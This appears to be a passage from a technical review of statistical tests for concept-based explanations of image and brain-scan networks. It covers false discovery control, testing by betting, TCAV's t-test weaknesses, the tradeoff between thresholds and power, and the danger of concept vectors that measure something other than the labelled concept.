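Xu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, with artificial labels that depended on only a few concepts. The false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target, and the method found more of the real effects as they grew stronger. But the artificial labels came from the kind of linear model that the guarantee assumes. With real labels and standard ways of learning concepts, the method selected more than 80% of the concepts, including colour and brightness when the task was to recognise handwritten digits. This does not necessarily violate the guarantee, because learned concepts rarely have a coefficient of exactly zero. Adding a penalty that pushed small coefficients towards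 zero during training reduced the number of selected concepts. It also changed the concepts, so it does not solve the problem for a network that has already been trained.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test the predictions of a finished network instead. Let $H$ be a picture's activations, $\hat Y$ the network's output for a class, and $Z_j=c_j\cdot H$ the amount of concept $j$, measured along its vector $c_j$. They define three null hypotheses:

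| Scope | Null hypothesis | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | $\hat Y\perp Z_j$ | The output and the amount of the concept are independent. |
| All pictures, given the other concepts | $\hat Y\perp Z_j\mid Z_{-j}$ | Once the amounts of the other concepts are known, this one gives no further information about the output. |
| One picture | $\hat Y_{S\cup\{j\}}\overset{d}{=}\hat Y_S$ | Among activations that match the picture on the concepts in a set $S$, also requiring a match on concept $j$ leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. |

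None of these hypotheses is the same as zero concept sensitivity. Suppose the output equals the activation of one unit and the concept vector points along another, so the sensitivity is zero. If the two activations have a correlation of 0.5, the output and the amount of the concept are not independent, and a test of the first hypothesis should reject it. Concluding from this that adding the concept would change the output would be a false positive. The conditional hypothesis avoids this error only if the other concepts account for the correlation.

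The tests work by betting against the null hypothesis, an approach that *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) describes as a game between a forecaster and a sceptic. The sceptic starts with a wealth of $K_0=1$ and places a new bet at each step:

$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the stake, chosen before the outcome is known, and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. For the conditional hypothesis, the bet is roughly that one can tell the real amount of a concept from a substitute drawn to fit the other concepts. If the null hypothesis is true, the two are interchangeable and the bets are fair. The expected wealth then stays at 1, so the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20 therefore limits false positives to 5%, however often the researcher checks. Concepts whose wealth reaches 20 sooner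 rank as more important.

TCAV's t-test lacks this protection, since 500 runs with the same concept pictures can make a chance feature of those pictures statistically significant. But the betting guarantee depends on fresh data, and reusing the same pictures would not count as a new bet. The conditional tests also assume that the researcher can draw substitutes from the correct distribution. Teneggi and Sulam approximate this distribution from data, which they consider practical for about 20 concepts, and the guarantee weakens if the approximation is inaccurate.

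A recent test by Rane and colleagues has a similar null hypothesis. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, and tested whether its estimates were independent of each of eight concepts, given the person's true age and the other seven concepts. Employment status, which ranked as the most important concept after age in a linear probe, was not significant. Three concepts were, including the date of the scan, but according to ICON each accounted for at most 0.4% of the variance in the estimates. With 3,738 people, the test could detect dependences that most users would consider negligible.

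### The price of a stricter threshold

The usual way to reduce false positives is to require stronger evidence for each concept, which also makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose a researcher tests 100 concepts, of which 80 are irrelevant and 20 have real effects. Each test statistic has a standard error of 1, and the real effects average 3. The table gives the expected results of independent two-sided tests.

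| Threshold for each test | False alarms among 80 | Chance of at least one false alarm | Real effects missed out of 20 | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 98% | 3.0 | 19% |
| 2.1% | 1.7 | 82% | 4.9 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 55% | 6.7 | 6% |
| 0.05% | 0.04 | 4% | 13.7 | 0.6% |

The last row, the Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than two thirds of the real effects. The 2.1% threshold, which corresponds to a false discovery rate of 10%, would probably give at least one false alarm but miss only about five real effects. The better choice depends on the use. Someone screening a medical classifier for possible shortcuts may prefer a few false alarms to a missed shortcut, while someone about to retrain a network to remove a bias would want more certainty.

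More independent data can reduce both false positives and missed effects. To find 85% of these effects at the strictest threshold, as in the first row, the researcher would need about 2.3 times as much data. Adding pictures doesn't help a permutation test on TCAV scores in the same way, because it barely narrows the test's null distribution.

A false-positive rate of zero means little without a detection rate. Pfau and colleagues found a 0% false-positive rate for RCAV on ImageNet but had no detection rate for that dataset.

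One familiar success is not enough to fill this gap. If a method detects all of $n$ independent positive controls, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 5% for zebras and stripes alone, and 83% for the 16 successes that Rahman and colleagues' counterfactual audit achieved on matched positive controls. The controls should also include weak effects, since a strict method may detect an obvious shortcut and miss a subtle one.

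### A valid test of the wrong vector

Even a test with perfect error control can give a misleading explanation. The betting guarantee, for instance, holds even if a vector labelled "striped" mostly measures framing. More data then makes a mistaken conclusion about stripes more likely, because even a slight response to framing eventually becomes statistically significant.

The bird experiments in *α-TCAV* used two reference vectors for each attribute. One compared all birds that had the attribute with all birds that did not, so it could also pick up differences between species. The other compared birds within each species and averaged the results. The two could give quite different shares of positive sensitivities for the same class. The error of some smoothed scores, measured against the within-species reference, rose slightly as the number of training pictures grew. The paper attributes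 this to shrinking noise, which made the constant difference between the vectors more visible. The experiments used pattern-based vectors throughout, so using such vectors does not prevent species differences from affecting the results.

Negative-control classes can help find such errors, and a test with a valid guarantee would make their results easier to interpret. If chance produces false alarms in at most 5% of tests, but a concept is significant for 30% of a large set of control classes, noise cannot explain most of the alarms. Either the vector contains something other than the concept, or the network uses the concept for more classes than the researcher assumed.
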